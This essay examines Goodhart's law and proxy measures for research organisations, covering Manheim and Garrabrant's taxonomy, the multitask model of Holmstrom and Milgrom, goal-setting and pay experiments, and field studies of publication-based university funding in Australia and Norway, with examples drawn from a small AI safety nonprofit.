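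*Extremal* failure occurs when people push a proxy outside the range in which they learned that it works. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds above their design limits. Among crude detectors, one that finds more planted aims may well be better at finding natural ones too. But once a detector finds about 90 per cent of planted aims, further gains might come from recognising traces of the planting procedure, which natural aims would lack. *Embedded Agency* describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp.

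*Causal* failure occurs when somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Suppose that the group's most useful methods have usually led to invitations to speak at AI companies. The director notices this and asks every researcher to arrange two such talks a year. The number of talks rises, but the methods become no more useful, because the talks had been a result of their usefulness, not a cause of it. The director has deceived nobody, but a talk no longer indicates that a company was interested.

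*Adversarial* failure involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a funder ranked research groups by how many outside teams had run their tools, a group might ask friends at other nonprofits to run its tool once. Sometimes the reward itself creates the conflict. In other cases, the second party already had different aims and exploits its knowledge of the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this second kind the closest match to Campbell's law.

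The distinctions are useful because the mechanisms need different remedies. For example, a statistical correction for luck does not stop friends from running a tool as a favour, which needs a separate rule. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether regressional failure belongs on the list, since "Goodhart" suggests something going unexpectedly wrong and an imperfect correlation is bound to cause some error. But it grants that the size of the error can surprise people.

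### Picking the best of 20 projects

Suppose a director scores 20 candidate projects with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with their true value. The scores and the true values are both normally distributed. The director picks the project with the highest score.

The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.5 gives the chosen project's expected true value, which is about 0.93 standard deviations above the mean, or half as exceptional as it looks. There is also a 15 per cent chance that the chosen project is worse than the average project of its kind.

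Still, 0.93 is far better than the zero the director could expect from a random pick, and half of what a perfect proxy would achieve. Selecting by a weak proxy is a good policy here, as long as nobody takes the winning score at face value.

*Embedded Agency* recommends the obvious correction, which is to "just use Bayes". A director who knows the correlation can halve every score. This makes the director's expectations accurate but doesn't change the choice, because the scores stay in the same order. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a pilot on three models would count for less than an equally impressive pilot on 30.

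If the director considered 200 projects instead of 20, the expected true value of the pick would rise from 0.93 to 1.37. Raising the proxy's correlation with true value from 0.5 to 0.75 would achieve slightly more, 1.40, with the original 20 projects. Few small groups can think of 200 projects worth considering, so improving the proxy is usually more realistic.

### When the errors have heavy tails

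Extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution. In a distribution with a *heavy tail*, they are still uncommon but occur much more often. Errors in research metrics could easily have a heavy tail. For example, most detector scores might be off by a few points, while a bug that leaks the answers into the test raises a useless detector's score to 99 per cent.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how much these tails matter. It models the measure as the goal plus an error and examines whether the measure still correlates with the goal among the candidates that score highest. With normal distributions it does, but the correlation weakens as selection gets stricter. An overall correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.33 among the top half of candidates, 0.21 among the top 5 per cent and 0.18 among the top 1 per cent.

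Heavy-tailed errors can turn the correlation negative. Suppose that true values lie between 0 and 1 but a project needs a score of 10 to get through. A project worth 1 then needs an error of at least 9, and a worthless project needs at least 10. Heavy-tailed errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. For a power law with exponent 3.5, the average excess is 6 for the valuable project and 6.7 for the worthless one, so their average scores when they get through are 16 and 16.7. As the required score rises further, the expected value of the projects that get through falls back to that of a project picked at random.

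El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this case to derive a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be. With a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49 per cent of candidates, and with 0.99, at least the top 14 per cent. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. For a correlation of 0.5, their formula, √(1/ρ² − 1), gives 173 per cent, which would rule out selection altogether. They derived the rule for proxies with small errors, so it doesn't properly apply to a correlation this low, but it still shows how much the reassuring result for 20 projects depends on the normal distribution.

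The rule also assumes that the goal has an upper limit, but the value of research may not have one. If a few results account for most of the value, the goal has a heavy tail too, and the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the highest scores are the most trustworthy, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an extremely good project than from an extreme error. If the error's tail is heavier, the harm may still appear only under very harsh selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, with a very accurate proxy, it appears when they keep about one candidate in four million.

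All these results assume that the size of the error is unrelated to the quality of the project. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and sorts the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal.

| Form of the law | What happens as selection gets harsher | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
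| Benign | The proxy becomes uninformative, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normally distributed goal and error |
| Weak | The goal's expected value stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error unrelated to it |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest for the worst candidates |

The choice among 20 projects is an example of the benign form. The strong form is more worrying, and it is plausible in research. Someone whose method works poorly has more reason to keep adjusting the test until the method passes, so the worst projects may well have the largest errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of this kind, doubling the score needed for selection divides the expected true value by four if the error follows a power law with exponent 3, and by 16 if the exponent is 5. The higher exponent means a lighter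 tail, which is worse here because extreme errors then occur only for even poorer candidates.

These proofs assume particular distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice, and without such studies a director cannot know which row of the table applies. A simple precaution is to look for a bug before celebrating an astonishing score.

### The multitask model

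So far, the director has chosen among projects that stay the same. Once people know what the director is measuring, they may also change how they spend their time.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard analysis of this multitask problem. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover, and argued that a fixed salary would be better. The paper's model shows under what conditions a fixed salary is better.

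Take a researcher who divides the week between two tasks. One is raising the share of planted aims that the detector finds, which the director can measure. The other is working out whether the detector would work on natural cases, which the director cannot. Call the hours spent on them *m* (measured) and *u* (unmeasured). The model rests on three assumptions:

- The effort costs the researcher the same however the hours are divided, so only the total *u* + *m* matters.
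- The researcher is happy to work up to some limit, say 40 hours a week, without extra pay.
- The unmeasured task is essential, so the work has no value to the organisation if *u* is zero.

Now suppose the director pays a bonus that rises with the measured result. Each hour the researcher moves from the unmeasured task to the measured one increases their pay without making them more tired, so they have a reason to keep moving hours until *u* reaches zero and the work is worthless. Even a tiny bonus has this effect.

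Without a bonus, the researcher still works 40 hours and has no reason to prefer either task, so the director can ask for the best division of time. If the value of the work is *u* × *m*, that is 20 hours on each task, for a value of 400. Any bonus reduces this to zero. A penalty on the measured result fails too, because the researcher would then abandon the measured task. It is therefore best to offer no bonus, even if the researcher does not mind an uncertain income. Economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of that uncertainty.

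Most tasks compete less completely than this. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a formula for tasks that compete only in part, or that help each other. Let *k* be the number of unmeasured hours that each additional measured hour displaces. Let *Bₘ* and *Bᵤ* be the value to the organisation of one more hour on the measured and the unmeasured task. The best bonus rate is then

(*Bₘ* − *k* × *Bᵤ*) ÷ (1 + *R*)

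where *R* is a positive term that grows with the noise in the measure and with the researcher's dislike of risk. The numerator is the net gain from one more measured hour, after subtracting the value of the work it displaces. If an unmeasured hour is worth three times as much as a measured one, and each measured hour displaces half an unmeasured hour, the numerator is 1 − 1.5, which is negative, so the director should not offer a bonus. Noise makes a worthwhile bonus smaller but cannot make a harmful one worthwhile. If the tasks help each other, as when writing clear code also helps a researcher think, *k* is negative and the case for a bonus gets stronger.

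Holmstrom and Milgrom support the model with patterns in real contracts. Home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do, and commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. This pattern fits the model, but they also mention that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void a deadline and could also explain the pattern.

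The model also suggests two remedies besides flat pay. One is to give the most easily measured tasks to one person and the hardest to measure to another, so that strong incentives for the first person can't draw effort away from the second person's work. A five-person group could set targets for the engineer who keeps its computing cluster running but none for the researchers. This works only if the tasks can be separated. Speed and care in running an experiment, for example, can't be assigned to different people. The other remedy is to limit competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected one, for example by capping the number of conference papers a researcher may submit each year.

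### Committed staff and outside rewards

Few small AI safety nonprofits seem likely to pay researchers by results, and many of their staff could earn more elsewhere, so a model of bonuses might seem to have little relevance to them.

Part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a director can pay a committed team flat salaries with some confidence. In the model, an organisation whose workers fully share its objective gets the best possible result without any incentive pay. Unlike most earlier models, it also assumes that people will do a fair amount of work willingly, which describes nonprofit researchers better than it describes most employees.

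But the director does not control all of the rewards. A funder who renews grants based on publications also rewards the measured task. So does a research community that gives status to benchmark results, or a future employer who judges applicants by their papers. In the model's terms, the funder is now the employer and the whole group is the worker, so the same distortion can occur even if nobody receives a bonus.

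Commitment to the work softens the result, but how much depends on the status that measured work brings. Suppose the researcher cares about the value of the work, *u* × *m*, but also gains status worth *s* units of that value from each measured hour. The researcher will then spend 20 + *s*/2 of the 40 hours on the measured task, and the value of the work will be 400 − *s*²/4. When the hours are split evenly, one more hour on either task adds about 20 units of value. If the status from an hour is worth a fifth of that (*s* = 4), the loss is only 1 per cent. If it is worth the same (*s* = 20), the loss is 25 per cent. If it is worth twice as much (*s* = 40), the researcher spends no time on the unmeasured task.

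So a small reward does almost no harm to a committed employee's work, even when the same reward would ruin an indifferent employee's. A grant that decides whether the group still exists next year is a large reward, which suggests that a director should worry less about internal targets than about the one or two numbers that funding depends on.

The model also assumes that everybody knows which tasks matter, which is harder to defend. Flat pay works in the model because the employer can tell an indifferent worker how to divide the time. In research, even the director may not know the right division. Committed researchers who mistake the planted-aims score for the goal will neglect natural cases even when they aren't rewarded for doing so, and Merton is a better guide to that problem than the model.

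### Outputs, rules or shared values

If measures are so risky, an organisation needs another way to keep its people working towards the goal. The management scholar William Ouchi compares the options in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), using research laboratories as one of his main examples.

An organisation can judge people by their output, make them follow rules, or choose and train people who already want the right things. Ouchi calls an organisation that relies on the last approach a *clan*. Which approach works depends on whether managers can measure the output and whether they understand how the work produces it.

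| | Managers understand how the work produces results | Managers do not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure the output** | Rules or outputs (the Apollo moon programme) | Outputs (a fashion boutique) |
| **They cannot measure the output** | Rules (a tin can factory) | Shared values (a research laboratory) |

In the factory, a supervisor who sees every machine working properly knows the cans are good without looking at them. Nobody can write down what makes a good fashion buyer, but the boutique can check how much of the buyer's stock sold and at what discount. Neither method works for the laboratory. No set of rules leads reliably to a discovery, and people may take ten to fifty years to appreciate one. Ouchi warns that strict measurement in such conditions will probably reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

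Laboratories instead recruit a few people who have absorbed the values of science during long training, and maintain those values through what Ouchi calls rituals, such as hard questioning in seminars, professional meetings and journal articles. He says these rituals remind people of their goals even when they can't tell whether they are meeting them. In a clan, publishing a paper therefore has a purpose that has little to do with output, but a funder who counts papers turns publication into a target.

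Control by shared values requires members to agree on a broad range of values and to stay long enough to learn them, so high turnover is a serious problem. Ouchi says that people who work together must either trust each other or monitor each other closely. *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) restates this choice in terms of how far people's goals differ and how hard their performance is to judge.

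Five researchers who chose the same cause and share an office can meet these conditions more easily than a large company can. A funder who reads one report a year is not a member of the clan and has less reason to trust it, which may be why organisations so often start measuring because of a grant. Ouchi's argument is conceptual, and he did not test whether laboratories that rely on shared values make more discoveries. He illustrates his scheme well with the parts division of a large company, which he worked with for two years. Only 22 people did all the purchasing there, because competing suppliers set the prices, while the warehouse needed about 1,400.

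### Unmeasured organisations drift too

Advocates of measurement can draw much of their reply from the same writers. Ouchi concedes that evaluation in a clan is subtle and slow, so a clan without strong commitment can drift "quite far off course before being corrected". Merton's officials lost sight of their purpose through rules alone, without any measurement. He also noticed that colleagues who feel they share a common fate tend to defend their own interests against the people they are supposed to serve, and that pride in a craft makes people resist changes to it.

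A small safety group is vulnerable to all of this. Its members may have joined because they already believed in interpretability, and they have spent years becoming good at it. If the approach is a dead end, the people best placed to say so may never have applied, or may have left. The group can keep holding seminars and writing papers as before, because rituals, like rules, can become ends in themselves. Flat pay doesn't help either if the whole group agrees on the wrong way to divide its time.

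It is fairer to compare a proxy with the group's own judgement, which is usually the alternative and also has errors, than with perfect knowledge of the goal. Suppose a director must choose one of 20 projects. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, picking the project with the highest proxy score yields an expected true value 0.93 standard deviations above the average. If the director's judgement has a correlation of only 0.3, picking by judgement yields 0.56. Most directors do not know how well their judgement correlates with true value, and colleagues who share their assumptions are poorly placed to estimate it.

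Even a proxy that would make a bad target can reveal drift if little depends on it. A score of 78 per cent on planted aims is weak evidence about real models. But if the researchers believed their detector was getting better each year and the score fell to 50 per cent on new planted cases made by outsiders, they would have good reason to doubt their judgement.

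## Experiments on targets, bonuses and measures

Experimenters can test parts of this theory by randomly giving some people a target or a bonus and others none, then comparing what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably an effect of the target or bonus. None of the OKR studies allowed that inference. The oldest and largest body of these randomised experiments favours targets.

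### Hard goals and learning goals

In 1990 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting. People with a specific, difficult goal, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions, usually did better than people told only to do their best. The tasks included solving anagrams, thinking of creative uses for an object, doing sit-ups, sewing and welding (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004, *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*). By 2004 more than 500 studies supported the finding, according to Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004) in *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*.

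Most of these tasks were straightforward, so people could do better simply by working harder. In 1989 Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman used an air traffic control simulation instead, and found that a specific high goal made people who were still learning the task perform worse than people who were doing their best.

Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, tested 114 business students on a simple and a complex scheduling task. On the simple task, students with a target for results did better than those asked to do their best. On the complex task they did worse, and students with a *learning goal*, which asks people to discover a certain number of strategies, did best. Learning goals hindered students on the simple task. Seijts and Latham (2001), in *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals*, confirmed the advantage of learning goals in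 a class-scheduling task.

The 2004 experiment by Seijts and colleagues is closer to running an organisation. In it, 170 business students each ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 simulated years. Each began with 7 per cent of the market and could act in ten areas, such as pricing, advertising and alliances with other companies. Five strategies worked well for the first eight years. Then the industry was deregulated, and two other strategies became the most effective.

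| Goal | Students | Average market share at the end | Students who reached 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win as much market share as possible | 59 | 7.5% | 6 |
| Reach a market share of 21% | 61 | 6.4% | 1 |
| Find and use at least six strategies | 50 | 11.1% | 8 |

Over the whole simulation, the students with the learning goal averaged 0.58 standard deviations more market share than those with the 21 per cent target, and 0.47 more than those doing their best. The target group did no better than the group without a target. Students with the learning goal also bought more information and took 102 minutes, against 91 for the target group.

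Part of this advantage may have come from hints in the learning goal. Its instructions told students that thinking about strategies leads to higher performance, and six was close to the number of strategies that worked. A research director who asks for six explanations of a failure does not know whether six exist or whether any of them is useful.

There is also evidence against learning goals. Brown and Seijts (2006) randomly assigned 38 student teams to training in learning goals, training in outcome goals or an instruction to do their best, and the teams with learning goals performed worst. Brown and Seijts suggest that the teams did not need learning goals because they already had scales for observing their own behaviour. That may be right, but with about 13 teams in each group, the result could also be due to chance, as could a modest result in favour of learning goals.

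*Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) advises setting a learning goal when the work mainly requires new knowledge, and a performance goal when it mainly requires effort. The interpretability nonprofit could replace "raise the share of planted aims found from 60 to 80 per cent" with "find and test four reasons why the detector misses planted aims". The new goal resembles the key result that consists of answering a question, and the experiments give some support for goals of this kind. But it is still a count, and a team in a hurry could list four trivial reasons. In the simulation, market share would have revealed that a student had done this.

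### One word short

Targets can also change what people report. Schweitzer and colleagues asked 154 undergraduates to make words from a set of seven letters in each of seven one-minute rounds. They told one group to do its best and set another a goal of nine words a round, the 90th percentile in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

Afterwards, the students checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, and the third group paid itself from an envelope of cash. Lying therefore looked undetectable, but the researchers could match each answer sheet to a workbook without learning whose it was, because an extra round had used a different set of letters for each student.

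| | No goal | Goal of nine words | Goal of nine words and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Made at least one false claim of nine words | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Claimed nine after making exactly eight | 4 of 27 rounds | 10 of 29 rounds | 16 of 33 rounds |

Most students never overstated their results. Those in the goal groups who did tended to do so when they were closer to the goal, averaging 7.5 valid words in the rounds they misreported and 5.0 in the rounds they honestly reported as missed. Carelessness doesn't explain the overstatements well, because careless students would have understated their results as often as they overstated them. Only one student took money for a round without also claiming to have met the goal, and that student took a single dollar.

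The comparison between the first two groups suggests that a goal can encourage misreporting even when no money depends on it. This is especially relevant to OKRs, whose advocates rely on keeping grades separate from pay. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, a difference this large in overall misreporting would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The evidence that the paid goal increased misreporting is much stronger.

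The experiment also gave goals little opportunity to improve performance. Students made an average of 5.5 words without a goal, 5.8 with a goal and 6.2 with a goal they were paid for reaching, but these differences could be due to chance. Schweitzer and colleagues think the one-minute limit was partly responsible, since goals work largely by making people persist. They add that goals may not increase misreporting much where others can check the work, and that goals people set for themselves may have different effects.

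Five researchers who can rerun each other's code have less opportunity to lie than these students had, but they still make judgement calls. If the detector finds 78 per cent of planted aims and the target is 80, somebody has to decide whether a few borderline detections count, and the experiment suggests that people's judgement is least reliable when they are just short of a target. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* suggests a further risk for groups that set hard goals every quarter, because one high goal after another may wear down the self-control that keeps people honest.

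### "Goals Gone Wild" and the reply

Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman extended this criticism in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009). They argue that goals can lead people to neglect whatever has no goal, take unwise risks, behave unethically, learn less and lose interest in the work, and can damage an organisation's culture. They compare goal setting to a prescription drug, which needs careful dosing and a warning label. However, they acknowledge the main finding of hundreds of studies in many countries, that specific, challenging goals improve performance.

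Locke and Latham replied the same year, accusing the critics of relying on anecdotes and reading the research selectively. The critics answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), and the exchange ended with *Science and Ethics: What Should Count as Evidence Against the Use of Goal Setting?* (Latham and Locke, 2009).

Each kind of evidence misses something. In an example that Schweitzer and colleagues had already used, the retailer Sears set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car repair shops in the early 1990s. California regulators found that the shops made unnecessary repairs 90 per cent of the time, and the chairman admitted that the goals had created an environment in which "mistakes did occur". One case shows that goals can contribute to serious harm, but not how often they do, so Locke and Latham's complaint about anecdotes seems fair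 on this point.

Their 500 studies have a different weakness. A typical goal-setting experiment gives each participant one task and scores only that task, so it can't detect whether participants neglected something else. Experiments that measure more than one outcome sometimes find a small version of the multitask problem. In negotiation studies that Schweitzer and colleagues cite, for example, challenging goals improved individual negotiators' results but reduced the two sides' joint profit.

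The two camps disagree less about research than their papers' titles suggest. The critics argue, among other things, that goals inhibit learning, and Latham's experiments show that performance goals work badly when people have a lot to learn. Latham concludes that managers should set a different kind of goal, while the critics want them to set fewer goals. Neither side recommends a hard numerical target for a task that nobody yet knows how to do.

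### Pay that tolerates early failure

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested whether pay discourages people from trying new approaches. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods at a Harvard laboratory. In each period they chose the stand's location, the lemonade's colour and recipe, and the price, from more than six million possible combinations. A letter from the previous manager recommended a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district, the only location the manager had tried.

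The best location was the school, but the old recipe did not work there. Children wanted sweet, cheap, pink lemonade, so a participant who moved the stand would usually lose money before finding something better. Participants could either refine what already worked or risk losing money while they explored.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to five pay schemes, with between 46 and 78 people in each.

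| Pay scheme | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | At the school in period 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from periods 11–20 only ("exploration contract") | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration contract, but the experiment ends after period 10 if profits are low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with compensation of 250 francs if it ends early | 59% | 65% |

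The last column leaves out people whose experiment ended early. The francs were laboratory money worth one US cent each.

The exploration contract did not penalise early failures and paid well for later success. Participants on this contract explored most and earned the highest average profit for the stand, 111 francs per period, compared with 102 under the fixed wage and 96 under ordinary performance pay. People on performance pay spent about as long on each decision as people on the exploration contract, but they spent that time refining the old recipe.

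People on the fixed wage explored fairly freely but less systematically than those on the exploration contract. Only 55 per cent kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 per cent under the exploration contract. They were more likely to find the school than people on performance pay, although that difference could be chance. Some people on the fixed wage recorded everything without being rewarded for it, and they achieved higher maximum profits than the others. Researchers who joined a nonprofit because they care about its cause are probably more like the people who recorded everything.

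The threat of being stopped early is the closest match to a grant that may not be renewed. This threat cancelled the benefit of the exploration contract, even though participants could avoid being stopped by staying in the business district. Compensating participants who were stopped early restored some of the exploration. For a small nonprofit, the equivalents would be a long grant or a few months of guaranteed funding after a grant ends. The evidence for compensation is the weakest part of the experiment, because compensation had no clear effect on how many people had found the school by period 10 when Ederer and Manso counted everyone, including those about to be sent home.

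They also checked whether participants were simply taking the contract as a hint, since someone paid only for later profits might infer that exploring is wise. In a further test, participants saw both the exploration contract and the performance contract and rolled a die to decide which they got. Of those assigned the exploration contract, 69 per cent ended at the school, so most of the effect seems to come from the pay itself.

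Large replication projects in the social sciences have confirmed only about half of the findings they tested, so a repeat of this experiment would be valuable. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, an entry in the American Economic Association's register of randomised trials (the AEA RCT Registry), describes one that began in Shanghai in March 2025. The researchers planned to include at least 379 people in China and later added at least 144 in Massachusetts. In March 2026 the registry listed the replication as ongoing, with an end date of 15 April. Another study, whose plan is also in the registry, keeps ordinary performance pay and tests whether redirecting people's attention is enough to make them explore. That would be an easier remedy for a group that can't change how its funder pays it.

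Strong rewards can encourage novelty. *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large life sciences company that compared a single prize for the best innovation with the same total divided among the ten best. The single prize produced significantly more novel work, and the effect was much larger for teams than for individuals. A likely reason is that a competent, safe entry can win one of ten prizes but rarely the only one. Like the exploration contract, the single prize makes an ordinary success worth little more than a failure. A yearly target that any competent project can meet has the opposite effect.

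### When people mistake the measure for the strategy

The students who claimed a ninth word knew they had made only eight. Surrogation is a more innocent mistake, in which people sincerely treat a measure as if it were what it represents. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* compares it to counting steps to become healthier, then treating the count as health and forgetting about diet. A researcher who surrogates believes the detector has improved because the planted-aims score has risen, unlike one who knowingly inflates the score to please a funder.

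In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012, *Lost in translation*) found that managers tend to use measures as substitutes for the strategy behind them, but do so less when their pay depends on several measures of the same strategic aim. One plausible explanation is that the measures sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds managers that none of them is the aim itself.

In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler then found that managers who helped select a strategy were less prone to surrogation. A group of five can easily apply this by choosing its research strategy together before anyone proposes a metric. However, people may find it harder to abandon a strategy they chose themselves.

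A third remedy is to let people adapt their measures. In an experiment on product innovation, Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang found that a flexible measurement system can reduce surrogation (*Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, 2023). Research groups often need this flexibility anyway, because a metric chosen in January may rest on an assumption that an experiment disproves in March. But flexibility also lets a group drop any metric that makes it look bad, so it helps to write down the reason for each change.

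Brain imaging suggests a possible reason why the mistake is so common. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases describing measures than to phrases describing strategies. A measure such as "found 78 per cent of planted aims" may be easier to think about than a goal such as "can detect concealed aims". That would explain why surrogation can happen to people who have nothing to gain from it, though the study doesn't show that concreteness causes bad decisions.

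### From an hour in a laboratory to years of research

Most of these experiments are short. A student ran the phone company for about an hour and a half, and a lemonade stand session lasted about an hour. Nobody had time to build a reputation, get bored with a target or learn which results a funder likes. Over several years, the effects of a target could fade as colleagues notice bad reporting, or grow as people who dislike the target leave. Random assignment can show what caused a difference during a session, but not which of these would happen later.

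Ederer and Manso also knew the right answer, because they chose the profits so that the school was the best location. If the business district had been best, the same contract would have made people waste time looking elsewhere. Nobody can tell the interpretability nonprofit whether there is a better approach it has not tried. The experiment therefore shows how to get people to explore, but not how much a safety group should.

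The exploration contract is also hard for a safety group to copy. It tolerates early failure but pays for later success, which the computer could calculate exactly from the stand's profit. A safety group can give its researchers two years without judging their results, but it has no equivalent of that profit to reward at the end. The arrangement is then closer to the fixed wage, under which people explored but often failed to record what they had tried, though the director can at least ask for records.

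## Field studies of researchers and agencies judged by numbers

Field studies follow working researchers for years, but they lack random assignment. Governments rarely choose by lottery which universities a new funding rule will cover, so anyone studying the rule has to find a comparison group and argue that both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule.

### Paying universities by the paper

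Australian universities began reporting their publications to a national collection in 1993. In 1995 the government added publication counts to the formula that distributed part of their research money. Linda Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculated that a paper earned a university 761 Australian dollars in 1996 and 3,307 in 2002. A book came to count for five papers. A paper earned the same amount whether it appeared in *Nature* or an obscure journal.

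Butler took the journals in the Science Citation Index, a database of scientific papers and their citations, and sorted them into quartiles by how often other papers cited their articles. She then tracked the universities' share of the world's papers in each quartile.

| Journals, by citations per paper | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quartile | −2% | +28% |
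| Second quartile | −8% | +15% |
| Third quartile | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quartile | −4% | +100% |

She compared the universities with the rest of Australian research, made up of hospitals, government agencies and CSIRO, the national science organisation. The formula did not apply to these institutions, and their output shows no turning point in those years. She also checked two other explanations. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. In nearly every field, the largest increase was in the bottom quartile.

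The formula, or the culture of evaluation around it, therefore probably raised the number of papers in the index. But some of the increase may have been papers that researchers would have written anyway and moved to indexed journals, which auditors accepted without question. Universities had to prove that journals outside the index used peer review.

Fifteen universities grew fastest in the bottom quartile, while James Cook University grew fastest in the top one. Butler puts this difference down to conflicting signals, because researchers face different measures when they apply for a grant, seek promotion or look for a new job.

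### Did the research get worse?

Both sides of the later dispute accept that Australian universities published more. They disagree about whether the research lost influence.

In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler used relative citation impact, which is a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers. Australia's was falling, and its rank among 11 OECD countries dropped from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993. She attributed the decline to more of the country's papers appearing in journals that other scientists seldom cited.

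Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series and came to the opposite conclusion. Australia's share of the world's research and the quality of its work had both risen, so its total impact was much greater. They wrote that if funding by output affected quality at all, the effect was "positive and not negative". They measured quality by the average impact of the papers, whereas Butler's explanation relied on the standing of the journals.

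The dates are a problem for Butler's argument. Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, the year the collection began and two years before publication counts earned any money. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019) reports her reply that universities knew about the changes and were responding well before they took effect. That could explain an early rise in submissions, but it is a weak explanation for a decline that began around 1988. Butler also objected that her critics treated low-impact journals as if they contained low-quality papers, which she had not claimed.

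Separating totals from averages resolves some of the disagreement. Suppose, with invented citation figures, that a university publishes 100 papers, 25 in each quartile, with an average of 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations from the top quartile to the bottom. If the number of papers in each quartile then grows by the percentages in the right-hand column above, total citations rise by 33 per cent while the average per paper falls by 11 per cent. The university has more influence overall, even though its typical paper has less. Colleagues had given Butler the optimistic reading, pointing out that output in the best journals had also grown. She answered that the government had designed the formula to reward quality, and that a count of papers does not measure quality.

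But van den Besselaar and colleagues found that the average rose as well. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, offer a possible reason why journal and citation indicators diverge. They followed Russian regions from 2009 to 2021, adjusting for research spending and patents. Regions that placed a larger share of their papers in top-quartile journals tended to publish fewer papers per researcher. Over the usual range, though, regions whose papers were cited more than others in the same field tended to publish more. Quality therefore appears to trade off against quantity when it is measured by journal, but not when it is measured by citations to each paper. This suggests how both Australian results could hold, but these are correlations between regions in one country and don't show that the formula caused either result.

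Neither side can show much about cause from national totals. Many other things changed in Australian universities in the 1990s, and a rise in quality over a longer period has even more possible explanations than a fall over a short one. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models and research evaluation that also describes the Australian dispute, adds that a convincing account must link the national policy to individual researchers and back to the national figures. According to *Introduction*, an overview of research on how governments steer science, reviews of such funding systems have found little convincing causal evidence of any kind. Butler's evidence on quantity is fairly good by the standards of this literature, but her evidence that the formula harmed Australian science is weak.

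### Rewarding better outlets

The people who designed Norway's formula in the early 2000s knew of the Australian results. Schneider's *Publications or Citations* explains how the formula works. Committees sort journals and book publishers into two levels. The upper level contains the leading outlets, which together publish about a fifth of the world's papers in each field. A paper in one of these outlets earns more points. Institutions divide the points for a paper by its number of authors, so adding names does not create extra points.

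Norway's international output rose considerably, but its citation impact rose only a little. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, compared Norway with Australia and found that Norwegian publishing had not shifted towards lower-impact journals, which they credited to Norway's two levels. A reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argues that their own evidence contradicts the conclusion that the Norwegian model worked better. If quality did not fall in Australia, there was no such decline for Norway's two levels to prevent.

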